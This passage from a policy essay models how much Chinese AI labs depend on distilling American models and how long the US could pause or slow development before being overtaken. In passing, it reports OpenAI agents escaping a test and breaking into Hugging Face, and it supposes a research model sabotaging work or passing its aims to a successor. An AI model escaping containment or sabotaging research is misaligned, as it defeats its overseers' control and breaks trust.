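DeepSeek still owed much to American work. When OpenAI announced o1, it said that RL had produced the model's reasoning, and that the model's accuracy improved with more RL and more time spent reasoning. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO seven months earlier, but GRPO simplifies a method OpenAI published in 2017. Records obtained by a House committee show that Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical help with R1. DeepSeek's decision to build language models was also partly a response to OpenAI. A source told AI Under Heaven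 that without ChatGPT, the company would probably have been working on self-driving cars.

R1 therefore shows that a follower that knows a major advance is possible can reproduce it in about four months without seeing how the leader's model reasons. It doesn't show how long DeepSeek would have taken to come up with the idea on its own.

A follower today may also be able to do less than this case suggests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Reasoning was then a new technique, and a small amount of reinforcement learning brought large gains. Leading American developers now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, so matching them independently takes far more chips than it did in January 2025.

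### Other attempts

In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, an improved version of GRPO, along with the code and data. They applied it to the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba base model that DeepSeek had used to compare RL with distillation. The resulting model scored 50% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek got with RL, after half as many training steps. The researchers copied no reasoning traces, but they relied on Alibaba's base model and DeepSeek's published method.

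According to its June 2025 paper, the French company Mistral trained Magistral Medium from its own base model with RL alone, using no traces from any other reasoning model. The AIME score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral used GRPO with several changes, some of them from *DAPO*. The model came out nine months after the preview of o1 and five months after DeepSeek had published a recipe, so independent training does not always let a follower catch up quickly.

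These papers can't rule out that the base models' training data already included other models' outputs. Fully documented models are useful here because anyone can inspect their training data. The best known is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. CNAS notes that the institute used distillation to develop it. One of the sources was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model. The institute also released versions trained with RL directly from the base model, but the base model's data included reasoning traces from other companies' models. So even the most open project hasn't shown what a developer could do without such traces.

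Chinese developers have since described much larger RL programmes. In June 2025, MiniMax reported that it had trained its M1 model with three weeks of RL on 512 Nvidia chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the later stages of training for its V3.2 model, mainly RL, had used more than a tenth as much computing power as the original pretraining. It had also built over 1,800 practice environments for the model. This work suggests that these developers can do more than copy. But DeepSeek also said in the V3.2 paper that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and Tang Jie of Z.ai made a similar remark about China and the United States in early 2026.

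Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be a more impressive example, but its origins are too unclear for it to serve as evidence for either side. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's gains and attributed them to changes in its architecture. Several researchers defended the company in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), pointing to the lack of evidence of copying. A later study found that K3's outputs closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on some prompts, while a DeepSeek model's did not resemble Anthropic's. The study's researchers warned that this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

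### ByteDance stops copying

ByteDance is the closest example of a large Chinese developer trying to do without American outputs. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly justified his July 2026 ban on distilling outside models by saying that distillation "essentially merely replicates Claude's existing capabilities". But AI Under Heaven notes that ByteDance had already forbidden distillation from closed-weight models, which include nearly all the leading American ones, since 2023. Before that, it had distilled OpenAI's products.

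Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind when he announced the wider ban, which had not yet had time to affect any model. If ByteDance was behind because it had not copied, the 2023 policy must have been the cause, unless Zhang was describing a setback he expected.

In April 2025, ByteDance reported that its Seed1.5-Thinking model scored 86.7% on AIME, against 87.3% for the strongest version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which had come out ten weeks earlier. If ByteDance followed its own policy, it got that close without OpenAI's outputs, which suggests that doing without them held it back only slightly at first. But a follower's own RL works best on maths contests like AIME, and outsiders can't check whether ByteDance's researchers obeyed the policy.

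By December 2026 the wider ban was five months old, too recent to judge its effect from later models. The Hindustan Times points out that ByteDance has other sources of revenue, so it can afford to offer inferior models while it becomes more self-sufficient. A start-up such as Moonshot would find that harder, which may be why others haven't followed.

### What happened after the autumn restrictions

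In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new defences had sharply reduced copying, and OpenAI has also tightened access. If the reply is right about how much copying matters, Chinese progress should have slowed soon afterwards.

There are signs that safeguards against distillation have slowed followers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is also having trouble with the new defences.

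But the United States restricted chips at almost the same time. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires some overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware blames Z.ai's delay on reduced access to chips. The Business Times' source says that the safeguards had already slowed GLM-5.5, and that the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

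The dates support the source's account. A rule that took effect on 19 November can't explain much of a delay to a model due that month, unless data centres had already started turning Chinese customers away. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

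Kyle Chan told VOA that limits on distillation should first affect post-training, the later stages that refine what a model can do, and so delay the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on computing power should mainly affect pretraining, in which the developer builds a new base model. But Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, whereas the delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion. If distillation limits were the main problem, Chan's distinction would lead us to expect roughly the opposite.

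The larger gap in test scores late in the year also provides almost no evidence of how Chinese developers fare without Claude's outputs. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data up to 1 September. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months was for GLM-5.3. Z.ai released that model before Anthropic announced its defences, and Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing it, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

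They also still have access to some American outputs. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says Moonshot has started distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. The switch may make little difference for routine work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says most distillation uses another model to process and refine existing data, which many companies' models can do, though one is usually best.

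A better test may come in 2027. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more than DeepSeek, chips are probably the reason. If all four slow by a similar amount, the loss of American outputs becomes a better explanation.

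Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That forecast is about computing power, so it shouldn't count as evidence that China needs to copy American models.

The restrictions have probably slowed at least one Chinese developer by weeks. The evidence is a single anonymous source, and two months is too short to show whether developers can adapt.

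### Why followers can still copy coding agents

Hiding a model's reasoning protects agentic coding much less than it protects maths. If a maths problem has a single number as its answer, nearly everything worth copying is in the reasoning. A coding agent's work is much more visible, because most of its steps happen on the customer's own computer and the model has to send its instructions there. To fix a bug, it might ask to open a file, change three lines, run the tests, read the error message and change another line. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that a follower can record the whole sequence and train on it.

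The recording doesn't include the reasons for each step, but a follower may be able to reconstruct them. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models. The follower can also use the tests to discard recordings in which the final code fails.

However, imitation is less reliable on long tasks. Suppose a student makes a serious mistake on only 1% of steps but cannot recover from one. It would finish a task of 100 steps about 37% of the time and a task of 300 steps about 5% of the time. The teacher's recordings show how to recover from the teacher's mistakes, but the student's mistakes will often be different, so the student needs RL to learn to recover from them.

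This is difficult for a developer short of chips because each attempt can take hours of computing. The developer also has to build thousands of realistic tasks with reliable tests. DeepSeek's 1,800 environments show that Chinese developers can build such tasks, although copied recordings give their models a better starting point.

Some researchers think followers could replace the leader's outputs. Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, argues that Chinese developers distil because China has no strong industry supplying training data, and that such an industry is much easier to build than one making advanced chips. He expects the end of distillation to be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and mild for the technology giants, which have data from their other businesses. His prediction about the giants looks doubtful, because a few months later Anthropic attributed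 the largest distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba, which is one of them.

### A range for unaided speed

Nobody has measured how fast China's developers would progress without American help. The best starting point is the estimate that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind without that help. The ratio of these lags is about a half, but to calculate a speed we also need to know how long the help took to make that difference.

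Suppose China has kept pace with the United States for T months, and X months of its progress in that time came from spillover. Without the spillover, it would have made T − X months of progress in T months:

unaided speed = 1 − X / T

I estimated earlier that spillover is worth four to eight months. The table shows China's unaided speed if it gained those months over one, one and a half or two years.

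| Months gained from spillover | over 12 months | over 18 months | over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Followers have been able to learn from American reasoning models for a little over two years, which favours the right-hand column. But the largest known copying campaigns took place in 2026, and if most of the gain from copying is that recent, the left-hand column is closer to the truth.

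The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. These estimates imply a similar speed of 0.33 to 0.67. Chinese developers could still copy existing American models during that year, so their speed with no spillover at all should be lower.

A reasonable range for unaided speed is 0.4 to 0.8, with 0.6 as a central guess. R1-Zero and Magistral make a value near zero very hard to defend. A value near one would mean that the millions of exchanges Chinese companies collected had barely helped them.

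The speed could also change over time. If Xu is right, it would be lowest just after American help ended and rise as Chinese developers found other data. The Institute for Progress's calculation also suggests a later rise, because it attributes the lag without distillation to China having fewer chips. On that view, China would fall to about 13 months behind and then keep pace, provided its computing power and methods kept improving as fast as America's. That assumption is generous, since some of China's methods come from American research and 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Tighter chip controls could therefore push the speed below 0.4 even if copying continued.

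The range is weak evidence for any particular policy. The spillover figure depends largely on experiments with small distilled models, and the period is a guess. The guess matters because eight months of spillover implies a speed of 0.33 if China gained it over one year and 0.67 if it took two.

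## How long a leader could pause before being overtaken

If the United States stopped improving its best models, China's developers could keep copying what American companies had already released. As they ran out of things to copy, they would have to rely more on their own research. How long the United States could pause before being overtaken depends on how soon they would run out and how fast they would progress on their own.

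The leader here is the United States, and the follower is China's developers taken together. Two simple models illustrate how long the leader could pause before being overtaken, given the earlier estimates of a lead of about seven months and an unaided speed of 0.4 to 0.8. The models are not forecasts, and they differ in their assumptions about China's own research.

### When copying shrinks with the gap

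The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966) studied a similar problem in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, which asked why some farmers and firms adopt new techniques sooner than others. In one of their models, the best available technology improves at a steady rate, and the technology in use improves in proportion to the gap between the two. Better-educated managers close the gap faster. The gap settles at a constant size if the best technology keeps improving, and shrinks towards zero if it stops. Followers never overtake the leader because they invent nothing in this model.

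Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied the idea to countries and assumed that each also generates some growth of its own. The leading country then acts as a "locomotive", and the others eventually grow at the same rate but remain behind it.

The gap model adapts this idea to AI. It measures capability in months of normal American progress, so the leader usually advances one month per month. The follower advances at its unaided speed, a, plus an amount that depends on the gap, g, and the rate of copying, c:

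follower's speed = a + c × g

If the lead has been steady at G months, the follower must have been moving at the leader's speed, which is 1. So a + cG = 1, and therefore:

c = (1 − a) / G

With a lead of seven months and an unaided speed, a, of 0.5, c is 1/14 and half of the follower's normal progress comes from copying. *America First* suggests measuring what proportion of a new non-American model comes from the public capabilities of American ones. That proportion is 1 − a in the gap model, so a good measurement would replace the roughest guess in the calculation.

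Now suppose the leader pauses. Each month the gap shrinks by the follower's speed, which leaves less to copy, so the follower's speed falls at a rate of c times itself. Anything that falls in proportion to its own size decays exponentially. After t months:

follower's speed = e^(−ct)

The speed starts at 1. By the time the gap reaches zero there is nothing left to copy, and the speed has fallen to a. The follower therefore draws level at the time T when e^(−cT) = a, which gives:

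T = G × ln(1/a) / (1 − a)

The table shows how many months a full pause could last before the follower draws level.

| Follower's unaided speed | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying plays no part) | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.6 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.4 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 16.6 |

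With a seven-month lead and the central guess of 0.6 for Chinese developers' unaided speed, the United States could pause for nearly nine months before they caught up. Lowering the unaided speed from 0.8 to 0.4 lengthens the possible pause from 7.8 months to 10.7, while extending the lead from six months to nine adds almost four months. If *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* is right that Chinese developers would hardly slow without American models, and their unaided speed is 0.9, a seven-month lead allows a pause of only 7.4 months. If their unaided speed were zero, they would never catch up.

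Nobody has shown that the rate of copying between AI developers is proportional to the gap between them. Benhabib and Spiegel also tried a version of their model in which copying weakens when the gap is very large, since a distant technology may be hard to adopt. This version fitted the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 better than the proportional one. Of the 27 countries that it predicted would grow more slowly than the United States, 22 did. But national productivity over 35 years is a poor guide to how language models are copied over a few months.

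A wider bound holds whatever form the copying takes. If the follower's speed stays between a and 1, it catches up between G and G / a months after the pause begins. With a seven-month lead and an unaided speed of 0.5, that is between seven and 14 months. The follower would take the full 14 months only if all copying stopped on the first day of the pause, including copying from outputs it had already saved.

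### What a short pause costs

When the leader pauses, a follower slows little at first, while it still has a backlog to copy. Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook this. If the follower's unaided speed is 0.5, a three-month pause cuts the lead from 7 months to about 4.3, compared with 4 if copying played no part. The follower's dependence on copying therefore preserves about nine days of the lead.

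Over six months the difference is larger, with a lead of 2.1 months instead of 1. But Chinese progress probably won't stall soon after American releases stop, even if half of that progress comes from copying.

The dependence matters more once the leader resumes. With a gap of 4.3 months, the follower has less to copy than before, so it moves at about 0.81 times the leader's speed. The lead grows again, to about 5.9 months after a year, and gradually approaches 7. If copying played no part, the lead would stay at 4 months.

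In this model, a leader that is overtaken can regain the lead. Suppose the leader pauses for a year and the follower's unaided speed is half the leader's. The follower draws level after 9.7 months and is just over a month ahead by the end of the year. The old leader then resumes at full speed, gains half a month on the follower every month, and retakes the lead in a little over two months without copying anything. This assumes that the follower stays at half speed after it takes the lead.

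### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can also slow down without pausing. If its speed is s, the gap changes by s − a − cg each month, and it stops changing when the lead reaches:

long-run lead = G × (s − a) / (1 − a)

This is positive whenever s is greater than a, so in the gap model a leader can stay ahead indefinitely as long as its reduced speed exceeds the follower's unaided speed.

Suppose the United States starts with a seven-month lead and works at three quarters of its normal speed, while China's speed without copying is half the normal US speed. The lead falls to about 5 months after one year and 4.1 after two, then settles towards 3.5. Over those two years the United States makes 18 months' worth of normal progress, which frees six months for safety work. If China instead moved at the normal US speed without any copying, the lead would be down to one month after two years,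 and China would draw level after 28 months.

If s is less than a, the follower eventually draws level, after:

T = G / (1 − a) × ln((1 − s) / (a − s))

The next table gives that time in months for a seven-month lead.

| Leader's speed | Follower's unaided speed 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 7 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.25 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 17.9 | 28.2 | never |
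| 0.75 | 28 | 56 | never | never |

A modest slowdown leaves a lot of room for error. At three-quarters speed, the United States would keep its lead for more than four and a half years even if China's unaided speed were 0.8, the top of the range. Half speed is riskier because the lead could last anywhere from 18 months to forever, depending on China's unaided speed, which nobody has measured.

A partial slowdown also delays the leader's progress by more in total than a full pause does. At an unaided speed of 0.6, a full pause delays progress by 8.9 months before the follower catches up. Working at half speed delays it by about 14 months, because the follower spends much longer with little to copy. A government reacting to an immediate danger may still need a full pause.

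The speeds in the table are not shares of computing power, and a rule that halved computing power for research would not necessarily halve the leader's speed. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last one, so American developers could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than people might expect.

### When the follower keeps pace from further back

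In the gap model, a follower that can no longer copy advances more slowly. The Institute for Progress's calculation suggests that China could instead fall to about 13 months behind and then keep pace without copying.

In the delay model, the follower can develop each capability by itself 13 months after the leader, or copy it after seven months. Copying is quicker, so the follower is normally seven months behind. This resembles the other model in Nelson and Phelps's paper, in which people adopt every new technique after a fixed time, except that here the follower can also develop capabilities without copying.

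A pause doesn't slow the follower's copying for the first seven months, because the leader had already done the work being copied. By then the follower has roughly matched everything the leader released, and copying can't take it any further. Its own research is still six months short of the leader's level, so it stays roughly level with the leader for those six months and overtakes it after month 13.

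| Months into a full pause | Lead in the gap model (unaided speed 0.5) | Lead in the delay model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.4 | about 0 |
| 12 | overtaken | about 0 |
| 14 | overtaken | overtaken |

The months of near-parity fit the usual result of distillation, in which student models score a little below their teachers. They also fit the view of some Chinese executives that copying can close the gap but makes it hard to go further. According to AI Under Heaven, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China "will forever be a follower" if it did not close the gap between originality and imitation. Epoch AI also thinks that copying mainly helps followers catch up, and that only their own innovations give them a chance to overtake.

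Epoch AI adds that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leader later. If so, the delay model overstates how long the leader could pause, because it assumes that having AI models as good as America's for six months would not help China's own research.

Whether it matters that rivals have nearly caught up depends on the danger people have in mind. A pause becomes a problem after seven months if the worry is terrorists using powerful open-weight models, and after 13 months if the worry is which country has the most capable AI.

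The two models have different implications for repeated pauses. In the delay model, the lead after a three-month pause stays at four months until month seven. The follower then reaches the three months in which America made no progress and has nothing new to copy, so the lead is back at seven months by month ten. But China's own research is now only ten months behind, down from 13. Another three months of pausing would bring that down to seven, and until then the lead would recover fully between pauses, so the leader would see no warning. After that, each further month of pausing would take a month off the recovered lead, and after seven of them China would draw level through its own research. In the gap model, pauses have no such lasting effect, because once the lead has recovered, the leader can pause for as long as before.

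A leader that slows down instead of pausing also loses its lead eventually, whatever the reduced speed. In the delay model, a leader working at three quarters speed loses a quarter of a month of its lead every month to China's own research, so it can continue for 52 months before being overtaken. After a pause, the leader might regain some of the lost ground because it would still have far more chips.

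The 13-month figure is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth about one to two years. I estimated earlier that China would be 10 to 17 months behind without spillover, so in the delay model it would overtake after 10 to 17 months.

China could overtake later still if it failed to keep pace in chips. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen over the next two or three years as American companies build enormous data centres. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that researchers returning from America would help China much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

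### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take "approximately a year" to catch up after an American halt. The estimate starts from a raw lead of four to eight months and allows for China having less to copy. In the simplest halt the group describes, companies would have to spend all their computing power running existing AI models for customers. Those AI models would stay available to copy, as both models above assume.

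A year is somewhat optimistic under the gap model. With a four-month lead, it requires an unaided speed of about 0.06, which would mean that China could do almost nothing by itself. With a seven-month lead it requires 0.3, still below my range of 0.4 to 0.8 for that speed, and with an eight-month lead about 0.42. The estimate fits better if the American lead is nine months, the top of my range for the lead, because the required speed is then 0.55.

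In the delay model, China draws roughly level after seven months and overtakes after 13, so the estimate of a year is about right only if "catch up" means overtake.

I think nine months is a better figure for planning than a year. The gap model gives nine months for a seven-month lead and the central guess about unaided speed. A government that planned for 12 months and had only nine would find out too late. The evidence doesn't rule out a year or slightly more.

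The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States speed up again before China takes the lead. But it acknowledges that a country slowing down alone can't control the developers trailing it, so how much slowing is realistic remains very uncertain.

### What the models leave out

Speeding up again takes time. If an American company needed three months to train a better model after a pause, as in Epoch AI's example, it would have to restart three months before China drew level. In the gap model, with a seven-month lead and an unaided speed of 0.5, China would draw level after 9.7 months, as the table shows. The company would therefore have to restart after about 6.7 months, while its lead was still about 1.7 months.

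A leader might also come out of a pause with progress saved up. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate training data for later use, and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. Either would help the leader pull ahead again, but the sudden jump in capability could undo some of the safety benefit of pausing.

Both models hold China's unaided speed constant, although an American pause could change it. China might slow down too, which the AI Futures Project considers possible because China also wants AI development to be safe. It might instead treat the pause as its best chance to win and spend much more on computing power. A pause would also free up chips that American companies use for training. Some could end up with Chinese customers, though that seems unlikely while chips are so scarce. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon doesn't expect to have enough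 computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so American customers would probably take most of the freed chips.

The lead varies by skill, which a single number for capability doesn't show. China is closest in agentic coding, where the lead may already be near zero, so it could overtake the United States there within weeks of a pause and still be months behind in long cyberattacks. The models also treat the United States as one developer that pauses as a whole and has already released everything it has built. They leave out model theft and the possibility that AI speeds up research in either country.

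## Holding back releases compared with slowing development

In this comparison, the United States is again the leader, and Chinese developers, taken together, are the follower. Chinese developers can't distil an American model until they can use it, so delaying its release gives them less to copy while the American frontier advances at its usual speed. Limiting research slows the American frontier, but Chinese developers slow down only as they run out of things to copy.

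tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, include smuggled chips as well as spillover in what China's models owe to the United States. A release delay reduces distillation and the help that Chinese engineers get from using American models in their own work, but it has no effect on smuggled chips.

### A six-month release delay

Suppose the lead is seven months, China's unaided speed is 0.5, and American companies normally release each model as soon as they finish it. They then start holding every finished model for six months.

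For the first six months, American companies release nothing new, and China works through its backlog just as it would during a pause. In the gap model, China is 2.1 months behind the newest public American model after six months. But the American companies have kept working, so their best internal model is six months ahead of their best public one, and China is 8.1 months behind that internal model.

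New models then start coming out again, each six months late. With so little left to copy, China advances more slowly than the United States until it is seven months behind the newest public model again. If D is the length of the delay and G the normal lead:

long-run lead, counting internal models = G + D

| Months since the delay began | Lead counting public models | Lead counting internal models |
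|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| Long run | 7 | 13 |

The true lead grows from the start, while the commercial lead shrinks to about two months and takes years to recover. After six months, anyone judging the policy by public models would conclude that it was failing.

The result doesn't depend much on how fast China can advance alone. If its unaided speed is 0.8, the internal lead still grows, but only to 9.7 months after two years. If copying plays no part, the public lead falls to one month and stays there, while the internal lead stays at seven months. So even if the case against slowing down is completely right about copying, a release delay doesn't shorten the internal lead as long as development continues at full speed.

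ChinaTalk makes a similar argument, concluding that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. If following the United States is worth about six months to China, and American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, China loses about six months of new models to learn from.

Thirteen months is probably too high, though, because some spillover happens without a release. Staff change jobs, and companies sell the same training environments to several developers. If three quarters of copying depends on released models, the lead tends towards 7 + 0.75 × 6 = 11.5 months. Announcing what an unreleased model can do also gives competitors information, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

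In the delay model, China can develop any capability by itself 13 months after the United States. A six-month hold also gives an internal lead of 13 months in this model, but that is the maximum, so holding models for a year would leave the internal lead unchanged and cut the public lead to one month.

A long hold on releases might slow the leader too, because the company would lose sales and learn less from its users. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recalls that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out an approval system. He says this "genuinely slowed things down", though he may mean product launches more than research.

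Delaying a release gives a company time to test a model before outsiders can misuse it, but it does much less about dangers inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test, so a later release date would not have stopped them. Delaying a release also would not slow the use of AI to build better AI.

### Limiting computing power

A government could instead limit how much computing power companies use to develop models. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that each halving of computing power shortens the lead by about 3.25 months, so cutting it to a quarter would shorten the lead by about 6.5 months.

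American developers have about 16 times China's computing power, which would give them a 13-month lead if China copied nothing. Their lead is seven months, so copying shortens it by six. If American developers cut their computing power, the remaining lead would depend on how much copying still shortened it. Copying might still shorten it by six months, but a smaller gap leaves less to copy, so copying might instead close the same proportion of the gap as it does now.

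| Computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead if copying still saves six months | Lead if copying closes the same proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 7 | 7 |
| Half | 8-fold | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Halving the pace of development looks manageable on either assumption. Cutting it to a quarter could use up nearly the whole lead, although American companies would still have four times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals.

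These losses happen only once, provided that American computing power afterwards grows as fast as China's. A fixed limit would cause much larger losses, because the United States would lose another 3.25 months each time China doubled its computing power. The AI Futures Project lists both percentage and fixed limits as possible rules, and its own proposal uses percentages.

The conversion into months is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's figure of one to two years for a tenfold advantage in computing power implies that halving the advantage shortens the lead by 3.6 to 7.2 months. By the same figure, a 16-fold advantage provides a lead of at least 14 months. Since 16 is four doublings, one halving removes a quarter of the lead that computing power provides, whichever conversion is right.

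Reducing China's supply of computing power would offset some of the lead lost by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented overseas data centres provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. If November's chip rule removed all of that third, American companies could give up a third of their own and keep the same advantage. At 3.25 months per doubling, that equals about 1.9 months. The six months in the article's title refer to a lead in computing power, not capability. The article also expresses doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

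### What companies would do with the spare chips

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The group imagines these minimums starting when AI can fully automate coding.

Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. Auditors could let it keep some details secret, such as a model's architecture, but would make sure it published any advance in capability. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

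Auditors with the same access as employees would check the rest. Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy data generated by AI. Otherwise a company could sell computing time to a friendly customer, who would use it to generate training data and sell the data back.

The group assumes that safety research would add as much to capabilities as another 5% of computing power, so companies would effectively have 10% for development. American firms now spend more than half their computing power on RL and related techniques, according to the Hindustan Times. Going from half to a tenth is a fivefold cut, which would set them back about 7.5 months at the current conversion rate. Under the two assumptions in the table, the United States would then have a lead of zero to three months. That rate may not apply once AI does the coding, but these minimums are a severe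 slowdown, much closer to a pause than to three-quarters speed.

They would also publish some useful research that China could read. The AI Futures Project says this is why it wants only safety research published when the United States acts alone.

The group's own main complaint is that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, rather than late in development, when the group thinks time is worth most. But it concedes that if companies can't prevent theft and distillation, spending longer at lower levels may be better, since rivals then have weaker models to take.

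### Limiting AI's help with research

Another of the group's proposals would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still build and sell better models, but their own researchers would have to work with older ones.

The AI Futures Project predicts that this rule would allow faster progress than the computing minimums while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are stronger. The rule would have the largest effect if AI was about to speed up research dramatically, and little effect if sceptics of such a speed-up are right. It would also delay the point at which a model used for research could sabotage the work or pass its own aims on to its successor.

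OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of what a developer would lose. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Under a nine-month rule, the company's agents would have completed tasks in October at roughly March's rates, or lower.

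OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. If each halving of computing power shortens the lead by 3.25 months, a 30% cut would shorten it by about 1.7 months. That is a rough upper limit on how much the rule would shorten the lead today, because the estimate is for losing the agents completely. The loss will grow as the agents improve.

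China complicates this proposal more than the AI Futures Project acknowledges. If the American lead is six to nine months, China's best models are at least as good as the nine-month-old models that American researchers would be allowed to use. Chinese researchers could also use the newest public American models, which American companies could not use for their own research. The United States would still have far more chips, but it would give up its advantage in research tools.

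The group sees the early public release as a benefit because society would encounter each model before the company used it to build the next one. Followers could also copy each model earlier in its life. Delaying release postpones both.

### Lost sales

ChinaTalk expects American companies to take a financial hit from slowing down, but says the lost revenue "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs".

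How much money a company loses depends on whether it delays releases or slows development. During a release delay, it pays for development as usual but has only older models to sell. The computing minimums instead reserve most of its chips for customers, and it could probably sell the extra capacity while chips are scarce. For comparison, the Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

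Some American start-ups already use Chinese models. Thorbecke (2026) has followed this shift since 2025 and says in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* that it became harder to ignore in 2026. These start-ups care about price, and they would have less reason to pay for an American model that was two months ahead instead of seven. A bank that avoids Chinese models for security reasons would probably keep its American model. ChinaTalk's claim is therefore more convincing for banks than for start-ups.

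### Slowing down and holding back together

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to reduce the American lead and suggests pairing them with release delays. A delay that lengthens the internal lead could offset some of the lead lost by slowing down.

The next table shows the gap model's results for two years of each policy, again assuming a seven-month lead and an unaided speed of 0.5. Progress is in months of normal American progress.

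| Policy | Internal progress | Lead counting internal models | Lead counting public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 7 | 7 |
| Six-month release delay | 24 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Six-month pause, then full speed | 18 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Three-quarters speed | 18 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Three-quarters speed and six-month delay | 18 | 7.6 | 3.1 |

With both policies, the United States gives up six months of progress and ends with a slightly longer internal lead than it started with. The lead dips along the way but never falls below 6.5 months. The drawback is that the best model the public can use is 4.5 months of progress behind the companies' own.

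The combination also leaves room for error. If China's unaided speed is 0.8, China would match the best public American model after a little over two years, but the internal lead would still be 4.5 months. Without the delay, a leader at three-quarters speed would have no lead left once China matched its public model.

### Access for vetted users

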